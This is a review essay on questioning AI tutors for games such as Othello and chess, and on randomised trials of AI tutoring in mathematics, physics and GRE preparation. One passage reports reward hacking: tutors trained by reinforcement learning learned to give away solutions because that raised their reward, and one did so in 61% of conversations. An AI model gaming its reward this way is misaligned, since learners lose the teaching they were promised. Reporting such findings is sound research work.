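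Of the four *StudentSim* styles, only the Socratic one asked leading questions. The error-remediation style stated the correction, the comparative style set the player's move beside the engine's best alternatives, and the strategic style emphasised long-term plans. A tutor can turn any of the other three into a question. Chessalyz also gives players questions to ask themselves in later games, such as whether they have a check, capture or threat available. This turns the last row of the table into a habit, which may help a beginner more than a rule with many exceptions.

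A follow-up question should usually be narrower than the one before it. In a sample conversation from *Turning Errors into Successes*, an adult had to write an equation for 500 feet of fencing around a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate in one side, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, which the adult got right, and then asked how the gate changed it. The adult repeated the first equation, explaining that "we don't need that side so I removed one x". That explanation revealed the mistake, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it. The adult's next answer was correct.

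### Choosing the next message

A tutor's policy is the part that decides what to do next. It can be a set of fixed rules, an instruction to a language model, or a model trained for the purpose.

Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect. *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach for a commercial open-world game that attaches conditions to each piece of strategic advice, such as owning a character who can play a support role. Software checks each condition against the player's account. If the condition is true, the coach gives the advice. If it is false, the coach suggests an alternative and names what is missing. If it is unknown, the coach looks for the information or asks the player. The coach mostly gives advice, but its rule for unknown conditions is also sensible for a questioning tutor, which should not ask the pupil where White played when the log already has the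 answer.

A prompt is easier to write and covers situations that nobody foresaw, but the model may choose badly. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) compared the approaches on school-level mathematics and science questions, with language models as students. The tutor could use six kinds of help: a hint, a smaller step, an explanation, a worked example, a request for self-explanation, or a contrast between wrong and right reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the simulated students solved 66% of cases within five messages when the tutor always gave a worked example, 18% when a model was prompted to pick the best kind of help each time, and 73% when a model was trained to choose.

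To train the tutor, the researchers generated one message of each kind at the same point in a conversation and let the simulated student try the problem ten times after each. If one message clearly worked best, it became a training example. The trained tutor began with a worked example in about 80% of the conversations on those problems. By the fifth message, it used one only 36% of the time and otherwise mostly contrasted reasoning or gave hints.

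These results are weak evidence about teaching because the students were simulated and the main score was whether they solved the same problem with the tutor's help still in front of them. That score favors telling students how to solve the problem. When the tutor always asked for self-explanation, students solved only 7% of those problems, up from 4% before any help, but self-explanation is supposed to help later and on other problems. On the science questions, a version trained without the conversation did slightly better than the one that had all of it, so the trained choices there may have little to do with the individual student.

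Other researchers train tutors by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and receives a reward for the good ones. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) explains that such tutors tend to give the answer away because, if the simulated student retakes the same problem, this is the easiest way to raise the reward. The researchers changed the test so that giving the answer no longer raised the reward. Without extra checks, their tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations.

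Few tutors connect every step from the learner's mistake to the next question and its result. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Sixty-two had an explicit teaching policy, but only 20 built an explicit estimate of what the learner understood, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do. Nine studies had all of these parts and also measured an outcome. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of Copa that connects more of these parts. Three agents use the pupils' logs to estimate what they understand, and a fourth decides how to help and writes the reply. CoSMoAgent, a related agent described in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026), also logs the reasoning behind each decision.

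A small tutor for Othello can mix the approaches, with ordinary code for the facts and limits and a language model for reading replies and wording questions. Its policy might look like this:

```
LIMIT  = 3      # consecutive questions about one mistake
moment = clearest costly mistake in the finished game
facts  = board before and after, White's reply, best move

ask what the learner expected White to do
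asked = 1

repeat:
    read the learner's reply

    if the reply suggests distress or a risk to the learner:
        alert the teacher; stop
    if the learner wants to stop:
        stop
    if the facts cannot settle the learner's claim:
        say so; save the position for the teacher; stop
    if the reply explains the mistake and the facts agree:
        ask for a rule; test it on one other position; stop

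    if asked == LIMIT:
        explain the mistake, using the facts
        if the learner also needed this in two earlier games:
            alert the teacher
        stop

    if the reply is "don't know" or a solution request:
        give a hint about one square, then ask about that square
    else:
        ask a narrower question about the missing or wrong part
    asked = asked + 1
```

The limit of three is a judgement rather than a research finding. *Turning Errors into Successes* allowed six guiding replies, but each conversation covered a whole problem that the learner had to finish, while a pupil who has just lost at Othello probably wants another game. The code should count the replies because a language model may miscount or keep questioning a learner who has given up. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, a script kept count and changed the model's instructions when it was time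 to explain.

The model still had the correct equation in its prompt from the start, with only an instruction not to reveal it. An Othello tutor could also have its code reject any early message that names f6, which would be a firmer safeguard.

Interpreting the learner's reply is the hardest step to do with fixed rules. A script could check the equations in the mathematics study, but only a language model can recognise the many ways a child might say "White had nothing to trap until I went there". The policy therefore compares the model's interpretation with the facts before it confirms anything. The model can still misinterpret the child, so a teacher should be able to see the whole conversation beside the game record, not just an alert.

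### During or after play

PEARL is a useful warning about timing. By default, it messaged the player every time they made a new link on the board. Li, Maram and colleagues compared it with Community, a tool without AI that let players look at other people's boards. Ten people with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science played one level for 20 minutes with each tool.

Most players preferred Community, and at least five of the ten minimised PEARL or stopped using it. They rated their frustration at 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with Community, where higher is worse. Four complained about interruptions. One said PEARL gave feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates", and another read a message about a piece they had already removed. Some of the same players liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them.

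Most players wanted help only after failing several times, though the number varied. One wanted a full explanation when far from a solution and just a hint when close. Another rejected hints because they felt like hand-holding. Li, Maram and colleagues conclude that such agents should stay available and let the player start the conversation.

That advice has a drawback, because learners who need help often don't ask for it. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites a school trial of Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, in which pupils used it in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. The paper's own tutor always started the conversation, and participants who used it found the session less frustrating than those who only read explanations.

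The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the mathematics tutor spoke after the learner had submitted an answer, while PEARL commented on work in progress. A tutor can therefore start the conversation itself if it waits for a natural break, such as a finished game, a failed level or a submitted solution. PEARL's players were also adults with technical training, so their preferences are weak evidence of what would teach a ten-year-old most. The final knowledge test covered both tools together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

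Waiting until the game ends also avoids giving hints in a game like Othello. If the tutor asks only about mistakes, a pupil questioned during play learns that the last move was bad before White has replied. The tutor could disguise this by asking about good moves too, but that would mean more interruptions. The simplest arrangement is to hold the tutor's own questions until the end and add a button for pupils who want to talk sooner.

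### A peer instead of a teacher

The tutor can act as a curious classmate instead of a teacher. *WIP* (Zhu, Sam and colleagues, 2025) describes SPARC, a game in which pupils shrink and travel through the human body in a rocket with an AI companion that asks them to explain what they are learning. The idea comes from research on learning by teaching, which suggests that people understand a subject better when they explain it to someone else. In Othello, such a companion might say that it would also have played b2, because the move turns over four discs, and then ask the pupil how White got the corner.

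The companion runs on a version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, which the researchers adjusted for education and run on their own machines. It stores what the pupil has done and said, and ranks events by time, importance and relevance to what the pupil knows. From this it calculates a "curiosity index" that helps decide what to ask.

In a 2025 classroom pilot, 60 pupils took a test beforehand and 44 of them gave usable answers afterwards. The average scores depended on the kind of module:

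| Module | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companion with questions from the language model | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| Companion without them | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Videos | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Hands-on play | 47.3% | 59.2% |

Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the companion, but the largest gain came from hands-on play. The modules covered different material, and the companion's questions were harder. Some pupils had discussed the first test or looked up answers online, which may explain why two of the scores fell so far. The companion asked mainly about science, not about the pupil's own decisions in the game, so the pilot can't show that a peer is better than a teacher for discussing moves.

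Learners can also misjudge how far to trust a peer. Cohn and colleagues designed Copa as a peer whose suggestions might be wrong, so that pupils would examine them critically. Some pupils assumed they were right and became annoyed when the suggestions failed. A pupil could likewise believe an Othello companion that pretends to like b2. A safer companion would ask the pupil to explain the lost corner and would never defend the move.

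## Experiments with chatbots inside games

In several experiments, people played a game or simulation with a chatbot available. Some of the chatbots coached the player or answered questions, and others gave feedback or led a discussion afterwards. The most detailed experiment used Othello, and one of its real conversations closely resembles the invented pupil's.

### A coach that knew the best move

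Li and colleagues studied adults playing Connect Four and Othello with and without a chatbot. They recruited people online and excluded anyone who claimed to be a skilled player. Participants also had to score at least 3 out of 4 on writing a prompt for a chatbot, so the results may not apply to children or to people new to chatbots.

Each person started with a puzzle, a position near the end of a game. They made the first move alone and said how confident they were in it before a chat window opened. Afterwards, without the chatbot, they solved puzzles that used the same strategic ideas but had a different best first move, which tested near transfer.

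In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. The researchers analysed 139 people, who solved one puzzle with the chatbot and one without. The score was the number of best moves they made in the second puzzle, from 0 to 3. In Othello, 111 people had the chatbot for one puzzle and then played two alone, while another 100 played all three alone. Everyone played Black against a program that always chose the best reply, and the score was the number of black discs at the end. Connect Four players had sent few messages, so the researchers required Othello players with the chatbot to send at least five.

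The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers gave it the player's best next move and a picture of the board, so that the quality of its advice would not depend on luck. They instructed it to help players reason for themselves but allowed it to give the answer on request, so it was a coach rather than a questioning tutor. About 31% of its Othello replies contained a question for the player to work on, and 41% named the best move.

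### Counting what players said

The researchers sorted each message by its function, which they call a dialogue act. Thinking aloud is one act and a solution request is another, and a single message can contain both. Dialogue act prevalence is the share of a player's messages that contain a given act:

prevalence = (messages containing the act ÷ all the player's messages) × 100

One Othello player sent nine messages and thought aloud in seven of them (78%). One message (11%) was a solution request ("where should i go then").

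This player made the same mistake as the invented pupil. They wanted to play g2, diagonally next to the empty corner h1, because it seemed to win the most pieces. The chatbot told them to check whether White could then take the corner, and they answered that White could not. The chatbot went through the diagonal square by square, and the player wrote, "oh i see i didnt realise diagonal counts". The player had misunderstood a rule, and the chatbot could correct this only because the player had said what they thought White could do.

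The researchers picked out this player and three others as extreme examples of different patterns.

| Player | Messages | Thinking aloud | Solution requests | Discs with the chatbot | Average discs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 33 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 78% | 11% | 41 | 36 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 50% | 41 | 26 |
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 0% | 19 | 36 |

Player 2 misread the diagonal. Player 1 wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. Player 3 asked more questions, but many were about whether the chatbot was sure of its advice. Player 4 lost badly with the chatbot's help, but used the conversation to work out the principle that White's corners matter more than White's edges.

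### What went with better play afterwards

In Connect Four, the 79 people who found at least two of the three best moves without help had thought aloud in a larger share of their messages than the other 60. The 79 had also asked for solutions, but they were more likely than the others to include some reasoning of their own. After noticing this pattern, the researchers used Othello to test it.

The table gives the Othello correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

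| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with discs in the game with the chatbot | Correlation with discs in the later games |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who kept asking for the next move did better while they had the chatbot and worse without it. Thinking aloud made no visible difference during the first game but was associated with better play later. A correlation of 0.36 is moderate and accounts for about 13% of the variation in players' rankings.

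The chatbot clearly helped players while they had it. They finished the first game with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for those who played alone. Their average was still a losing score, since 32 discs is a draw. In the two later games, players who had used the chatbot were ahead by only 0.25 discs, which was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range of −0.58 to +1.09 discs, or roughly −0.2 to +0.35 SD, includes both a small loss and a worthwhile gain.

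If anything, people who did well with the chatbot in the first game were less likely to do well in the later ones. Of the 29 who did well in the first game, 11 did well later, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly in the first game.

One group, the people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages, did finish the later games with more discs than those who had played alone. The average difference was 1.78 discs, or 0.59 SD, which would be a large effect if thinking aloud had caused it.

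### Why the study can't show that thinking aloud helps

Players chose what to write and were not assigned to think aloud, so people who paid close attention to the board may have written more about it and also played better later. The link between thinking aloud and later play remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the player's first move was right, how confident the player was, and how skilled the player thought they were, all measured before the chat began. But those measures hardly predicted later play, even among people who never had a chatbot, so the adjustment would have missed most differences in ability.

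The comparison between people with and without the chatbot also has a weakness. Li and colleagues recruited both groups through the same channels but do not describe assigning people to them at random.

The chatbot was more likely to ask a question after a player had thought aloud, and much less likely to ask one after a player had requested a solution. Players who thought aloud therefore tended to get more questions and fewer answers. Even if the conversations improved later play, the study can't separate the effect of the players' reasoning from the effect of the chatbot's questions.

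To test whether the wording of a message caused the difference in replies, the researchers replayed real moments from the games and changed only the player's message. Changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. Replacing a question about the next move with one about the last move, such as "How did b7 turn out?", raised the share that described the position from 16% to 94%. The shifts went in the same direction with three other language models.

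This part of the study shows cause and effect, but only for the chatbot's next reply. A tutor that follows the learner's lead will give answers to learners who ask for them, and those learners may be the ones who most need a question instead. Asking learners to explain their thinking may not be enough. Many players technically thought aloud, with messages such as "I'm considering G2. Does this work?", and often got the answer straight away.

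The labels are uncertain as well. Three language models labelled the messages by majority vote, and their labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.94 for solution requests but only 0.62 for thinking aloud. When the coder relabelled 65 of the messages, the kappa between the coder's first and second labels for thinking aloud was only 0.40. Researchers would need a clearer definition of thinking aloud before training people to do it.

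### Help whenever the player wants it

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and her colleagues randomly assigned chess students to two groups for a 12-week training programme. Both groups received tips at key moments, and one group could also ask for help at any time. Glessmer (2026) reports that the 216 participants were members of chess clubs with at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home, with reminders from their coaches and bonuses of up to $150.

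The students played against a chess engine set to their own level. Poulidis describes two kinds of help in *Research platform overview*. The app alerted players in every group when a position had a best move that mattered, and players in the second group could also press a button to reveal the move. The alert is a form of scaffolding because it signals when to think harder but leaves the player to find the move, while the button gives the solution on request.

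PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* reports that the group with only the alerts improved by roughly 64%, and the group that also had a help button by roughly 30%. PYMNTS also reports that both groups had the same total amount of help, which is hard to reconcile with one group having the button in addition to the alerts.

Players used the button sparingly at first. By the end of the three months, they were using it to reveal a move every three to four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. They knew this was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one told the researchers. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers tested them again weeks later.

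This is much stronger evidence than the Othello correlations because the researchers decided who got the button. The study also covered months of play instead of 15 minutes, and many of the players were of school age. It directly supports designing game tutors so that they don't reveal the best move whenever the player asks. It doesn't show that a tutor should ask questions, because neither group had a conversation about its moves. Both groups had AI help, so the study also can't show whether the alerts were better than ordinary practice.

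*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a gap in the same direction for logic puzzles, but its design was weaker. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, and then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, while those who hadn't solved 3.86. The researchers randomised only the cost of using the AI, so the gap may exist because people who found the puzzles harder asked for help more often. People's speed with the AI also overstated how well they could solve puzzles without it.

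Other game studies are more favourable to AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites an experiment by Bao and colleagues in which AI trainers for a strategic board game improved learning and narrowed a gender gap. Yao groups the trainers with technology that supports learners' practice but can't do it for them. The chess button could do part of it, because each press replaced a decision the player would otherwise have made. Much larger chess datasets exist, such as the Lichess records in *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), but those players chose whether to use AI feedback.

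### When the learner has to think of the question

In two other experiments, players could ask a chatbot their own questions. *Exploring the Benefits of Chatbots Game-based Learning in Science Learning Outcomes* (Chen, 2023) tested one with 202 seventh-graders in two schools. The pupils played a science game called *Summon of Magicrystal* for 50 minutes a day over two weeks. One group played without a chatbot, a second could click a button to ask a chatbot questions, and a third had the same chatbot along with example questions. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated.

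On a 16-question multiple-choice test marked out of 100, pupils who had the chatbot with examples averaged 49.06, and those without a chatbot averaged 44.46. The difference was statistically significant after Chen adjusted for the pupils' earlier scores, but it was small, at less than the 6.25 points given for one right answer. Chen also writes that pupils with the chatbot but no examples did better than those without a chatbot, but reports no score for them.

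The interviews help explain why the examples mattered. Pupils without them said it was hard to come up with questions because they knew too little about the subject. Pupils who had them said the examples drew attention to the relevant ideas and helped with the game. This is an argument for a tutor that asks first, since a beginner may not know what to ask. But Chen did not test such a tutor. The chatbot answered science questions, and pupils did not have to explain their moves.

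The same difficulty came up with adults in Allameh, Kostrzewa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating tutorial and conversational agent methods for Dark Souls—The Board Game*. They built a digital version of one battle from a complicated board game and a chatbot called SoulsBot. SoulsBot, which used no language model, gave instructions automatically for the first three rounds, and after that the player had to ask. It matched each question to a list of prepared ones and looked up the state of the game when needed, so it could handle "Why have I lost two red cubes?" as well as "How do I win?"

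Sixteen students played two battles, one with SoulsBot and one with a conventional step-by-step tutorial that contained the same information. To make the comparison fair, the researchers varied the order and used a different character and monster in each battle. After each battle, the students took a quiz on the rules. They averaged 69.4% with SoulsBot and 63.8% with the tutorial, but the difference was not significant. They also won about equally often with each.

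SoulsBot gave the right response to only 64% of questions. One player pointed out that a beginner doesn't know which keywords the program needs. Seven of the 16 players preferred the tutorial, three preferred SoulsBot, and six wanted both, starting with the tutorial and using the chatbot if they got confused later. Because everyone had one kind of help or the other, the study shows only that SoulsBot was not clearly better than a tutorial. With 16 people, it could also have missed a fairly large difference.

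Allameh and colleagues have since designed a version that uses a language model, which should cope better with unexpected wording, but they have not tested it on players. Even if it understands players better, beginners would still have to notice what they don't understand.

### Feedback and debriefing

*Embedding Pedagogical Principles into LLMs* (Branthôme, 2026) links the chatbot more closely to what the learner has just done. High school pupils play the game *Pyrates* by writing Python code. The researchers added a language-model assistant and restricted what it could write, following the theory that learners must build understanding for themselves. They then studied 241 pupils in real lessons.

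The assistant helped pupils progress through the game without harming their learning, and teachers had to step in significantly less often. This would help a teacher with a class of 30, but it does not show that pupils learned more. The assistant gave feedback on pupils' own programs, which is close to discussing their play but differs from asking them why they wrote a line.

Only one of these chatbots, a debriefer, was used mainly to ask people about what they had just done. In *Bot or Not?* (Evangelou, Mulders and Träg, 2026), 45 education students at a German university practised counselling in virtual reality. Each talked to a client called Lena, played by a trained assistant in another room. Afterwards, 23 students discussed the session with a human moderator and 22 with a chatbot running on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

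Both kinds of debriefing had the same three phases. Students first described their immediate reactions, then analysed what had happened in the conversation, and finally summed up what they would take into practice. Students with the chatbot also had a printed sheet with five questions to think about. The chatbot's instructions were the same for every student, so it presumably knew only what students told it about their session. Both debriefings averaged about 14 and a half minutes, but those with the chatbot varied much more in length.

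To find out whether talking to a chatbot was more tiring, the researchers asked students to rate three kinds of cognitive load, which is the demand a task makes on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. Extraneous load comes from bad design, such as confusing instructions. Germane load is the useful effort people put into understanding.

Intrinsic, germane and extraneous cognitive load did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect sizes were 0.18 SD for intrinsic load and 0.42 SD for germane load. The effect size for extraneous load, measured as a correlation, was 0.17, which is also small. Evangelou and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can lead a debriefing without placing an extra burden on students.

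The study is too small to support that firmly. With 45 people, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.85 SD or more. The largest gap was in germane load, the useful effort a debriefing is supposed to produce. Students who talked to the chatbot reported slightly less of it, and a real gap of 0.42 SD would matter. Answers to the questions on intrinsic and germane load were also inconsistent, which makes both results harder to trust. The researchers describe random assignment for the appearance of students' avatars, but not for the debriefings.

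This paper also doesn't report whether the students became better counsellors. It shows that a chatbot can take students through a structured set of questions about their own decisions in a simulation in about the same time as a person, but not that students learn as much from the chatbot.

### Feeling taught and learning

Students' impressions are a poor guide to how much they have learned. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport. Fourteen read an essay, 14 talked to a chatbot, and 15 played a text adventure with the facts worked into the story. Everyone rated how much they had learned, and the researchers sent them a five-question quiz 24 hours later.

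| Format | Self-rated learning (out of 5) | Quiz the next day (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.29 | 2.93 |
| Text game | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| Essay | 4.07 | 2.07 |

People who used the chatbot rated their learning highest and remembered the most on the quiz. People who played the game rated their learning lowest but remembered more than those who read the essay. With only about 14 people in each group, the quiz differences were not statistically significant, and the quiz ranking could easily change in a larger study. The chatbot group's lead over the game group in self-rated learning was significant.

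In the study by Alavi and colleagues, the chatbot was an alternative to the game, so there was no play to discuss. It presented facts and asked friendly questions, such as what the person would do with the money they saved. For questioning tutors, the study is useful mainly as a warning about measurement. The number of messages, their length and the time people spent were not meaningfully related to quiz scores, so a tutor that gets long answers out of pupils is not necessarily teaching them.

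Li and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello, with more participants. After the last game, players who had used the chatbot earlier felt more successful (2.95 on a seven-point scale) than those who had always played alone (2.51), although the two groups had played about equally well. The players who later did best without the chatbot had felt less successful while using it and found it harder to use. Player 4, who tied for the best later score in the study, complained that the chatbot "tended to just tell me to think".

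Chen's seventh-graders also felt more competent with a chatbot, whether or not they had the example questions. The chess players were the exception, since they understood that revealing moves would hurt them but did it anyway. A questioning tutor's popularity could therefore be a poor guide to whether it teaches, and a school that chooses a tutor by asking pupils which they prefer could easily pick the worse one.

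### The missing comparison

These experiments provide more evidence about giving answers than about asking questions. The chess experiment is good evidence against a button that reveals the best move. The Othello study supports the same conclusion and suggests that players who explain their thinking do better later. Chen's pupils and the SoulsBot players show why it may be unwise to rely on beginners to ask the right question. No experiment varied only the tutor's questions, so none establishes that those questions make anyone play better.

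The missing experiment would compare people who play the same game with and without the tutor's questions. Li and colleagues' Othello puzzles would suit it well. One group would finish a game, and a tutor with access to the engine's evaluation would then question them about their worst mistake. The other group would finish the same game and get no questions. Both groups would then play new positions alone, on the same day and again some weeks later.

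The group without questions needs another activity that takes the same amount of time. Otherwise, the tutor's group may do better only because it spent longer thinking about Othello. Playing another game would be a fair alternative, and many pupils would choose it. A third group could read a short explanation of the mistake, such as "b2 gives White the corner". The tutor's group would probably find it harder to outperform this group, since students in physics experiments with AutoTutor and human tutors often learned as much from a good explanation as from a dialogue.

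Li and colleagues propose assigning some people to think aloud and properly testing everyone's skill beforehand. That would measure the effect of thinking aloud, which is slightly different from the effect of a tutor's questions. Players can think aloud at a researcher's request without a tutor asking about their moves, and they can be asked good questions by a tutor but give no real answer. An experiment on questioning tutors would have to record both what the tutor asked and what the player wrote back.

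## Randomised trials of AI tutors in ordinary subjects

No experiment has yet settled whether a tutor's questions improve play, but researchers have run similar experiments with school exercises and exam questions. In the most relevant of these, the tutor starts from a mistake the learner has just made. A learner who writes x + 2y = 500 for a fence with a gate in it is much like the Othello pupil who played b2. Both made a definite error for a reason of their own, and a tutor can either ask about the reason or explain the error. The exercise is easier for the tutor, though, because it has no opponent and has one right answer, which designers can put in the prompt.

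Randomised trials are rare. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports that Stanford University's review of AI in schools covered 800 studies and found only 20 that could establish cause and effect. The blogger quotes a finding from those 20 that students who practised for exams with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than classmates who used textbooks. The review's findings were more promising for tools that help teachers with coaching and preparation. The blogger is openly hostile to AI in classrooms, and most of the trials below came out after April 2026, when the blog first discussed the review.

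### Questions against explanations

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University made almost exactly the comparison that is missing for games. They recruited American adults online and asked them to write an equation for a fence along a river. They paid and dismissed the 470 people who got it right. The 400 who stayed worked on three harder fence problems and were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of feedback after each answer. About 100 people saw only the correct equation. Another 100 also got a general explanation with a diagram, and a further 100 got both, plus two or three sentences from Gemini about any error they had made. The other 99 chatted with the questioning tutor.

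People who talked to the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On test questions that resembled the practice problems, they scored 0.24 SD higher than people who had read explanations, which puts the average tutored person at about the 59th percentile of the explanation groups. Explanations of people's own errors worked no better than general ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing the right equation.

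Asher and colleagues had predicted otherwise in a plan they registered before collecting data. They expected the questions to take much longer, teach nothing extra and feel like more of a burden. The chat did take nearly twice as long, but people found it more interesting and less of a burden than the other kinds of feedback.

The extra time is also the best reason to doubt the result, because some of the 0.24 SD advantage may come from thinking about fences for longer, whatever the tutor asked. A comparison group that spent the same extra minutes on more problems with written explanations would have shown how much of it did. The test also took place in the same short session, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted a week.

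Asher and colleagues' screening may also matter, because they excluded everyone who could already do a basic version of the task. In VanLehn's physics experiments, dialogue beat a good written explanation mainly when the material was too advanced for the students. An Othello tutor should similarly be most useful to pupils who don't yet understand corners.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger school trial, with similar but less clear results. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County Schools, an American district, practised mathematics with a program called Numi. After a wrong answer, pupils without AI could look at a worked example, while an AI tutor took the others through their mistake step by step. The Hechinger Report explains that pupils can easily skim a worked example and move on, and the researchers think the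 AI helped by making them slow down.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also randomly chose which pupils had to master a topic before moving on. On a delayed test, they saw the most encouraging results where the AI was part of this mastery system, but those gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material the pupils had practised. The fence experiment is a closer match to a questioning tutor, because taking a pupil through the steps of a solution is not quite the same as asking them why they went wrong.

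### When pupils lose patience

Teenagers in a mathematics lesson had less patience with questions than the paid adults did. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi is a mathematics platform that hundreds of British schools use in lessons, and LearnLM is a language model that Google adapted for teaching.

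Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong. Some pupils always received a written hint prepared for that mistake. The rest went into a text chat, and each time the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. The researchers gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructed it to guide pupils to find their own mistake.

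| Help after the wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | Any later attempt on the topic | First question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% correct | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking its messages | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The gap between pupils given a hint and pupils tutored by LearnLM was 28 percentage points on the question they had just got wrong, but only 10 points on the next topic. The next topic is the better measure of learning because pupils had to answer a new question without help.

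Students supported by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than students supported by human tutors, a difference of about 0.11 SD. The uncertainty range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the human tutors may have been just as good or slightly better. The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM's support was better. That is encouraging for a small exploratory trial, but the companies that made the tools also ran it. The human tutors could ask questions too, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of questioning.

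Seventeen experienced tutors supervised LearnLM and could edit or replace any message before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% of its 3,617 drafts with no changes or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. When they reviewed their edits after the trial, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts to adjust the pace of the conversation before the pupil lost patience. This was the reason for 44.3% of their edits, about 410 messages, or one in nine of all those LearnLM drafted. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised the problem. One said pupils often "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". Another described LearnLM congratulating a pupil on the right answer and then asking why it was right, when the pupil only wanted to leave.

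Without a supervisor, LearnLM would have sent those messages, so the trial can't show how well a questioning tutor works by itself. LearnLM rarely got the mathematics wrong, but it was poor at judging when to stop. The Othello policy sketched earlier has the same weakness, because it has the tutor ask for a rule and set another position even after the pupil has correctly explained what went wrong at b2. The tutors' edits suggest making this follow-up optional or saving it for the next game.

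Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. One tutor wanted to greet a pupil she had helped before, but LearnLM's prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a similar trade-off between AI's lower cost and the personal connection human tutors provide.

In a later study, Eedi's AI tutor matched human tutors at helping pupils in the moment but did not improve their standardised test scores, according to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026).

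### An hour with an AI or a person

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Handshake AI, compared human tutors with AI tutors working without supervision. The 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, practised for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Everyone took a 27-question test in either the mathematical (Quantitative) or language (Verbal) section. They then spent an hour in a typed chat with an AI tutor, on a video call with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and finally took a second test with new questions. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong on the first test.

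Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, which is about 0.38 SD, or between one and a half and two extra questions right. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with an uncertainty range from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more.

Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because that whole range lies within 0.25 SD, or 4.09 points, of zero. The margin is generous, since Kraft would call an effect of 0.25 SD large. The result also holds with a margin of 0.20 SD. It holds for the Quantitative section alone, but not for the Verbal section, where students with human tutors improved more on average in all three areas tested.

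Northcutt and colleagues analysed transcripts from 1,971 AI sessions but only 135 sessions with human tutors. Their equivalence test had 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test can draw on. This low number suggests that a few human tutors taught most of the human sessions, so the result depends heavily on how good those few were. The researchers also excluded sessions that students left incomplete, rushed through or interrupted by often switching tabs. If an AI tutor bored some students into leaving, their results would not count against it.

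*StudentBench* did not specifically test questioning either. It used 13 AI tutors, from cheap models to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and gave them only two short prompts, which left the teaching method up to each model. In the Quantitative section, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more problems right improved more. These are correlations, and keener students may have done more of everything.

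The price difference is much harder to dispute. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, compared with $75 an hour for a human tutor.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomised trial with 194 students at Harvard. Students learned more physics from an AI tutor than in a class where they worked actively on problems. Hendrick (2025), in *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring*, calls the trial perhaps the most rigorous evaluation of tutoring with GPT-4 up to that time, because it compared the tutor with a well-run active class instead of a lecture.

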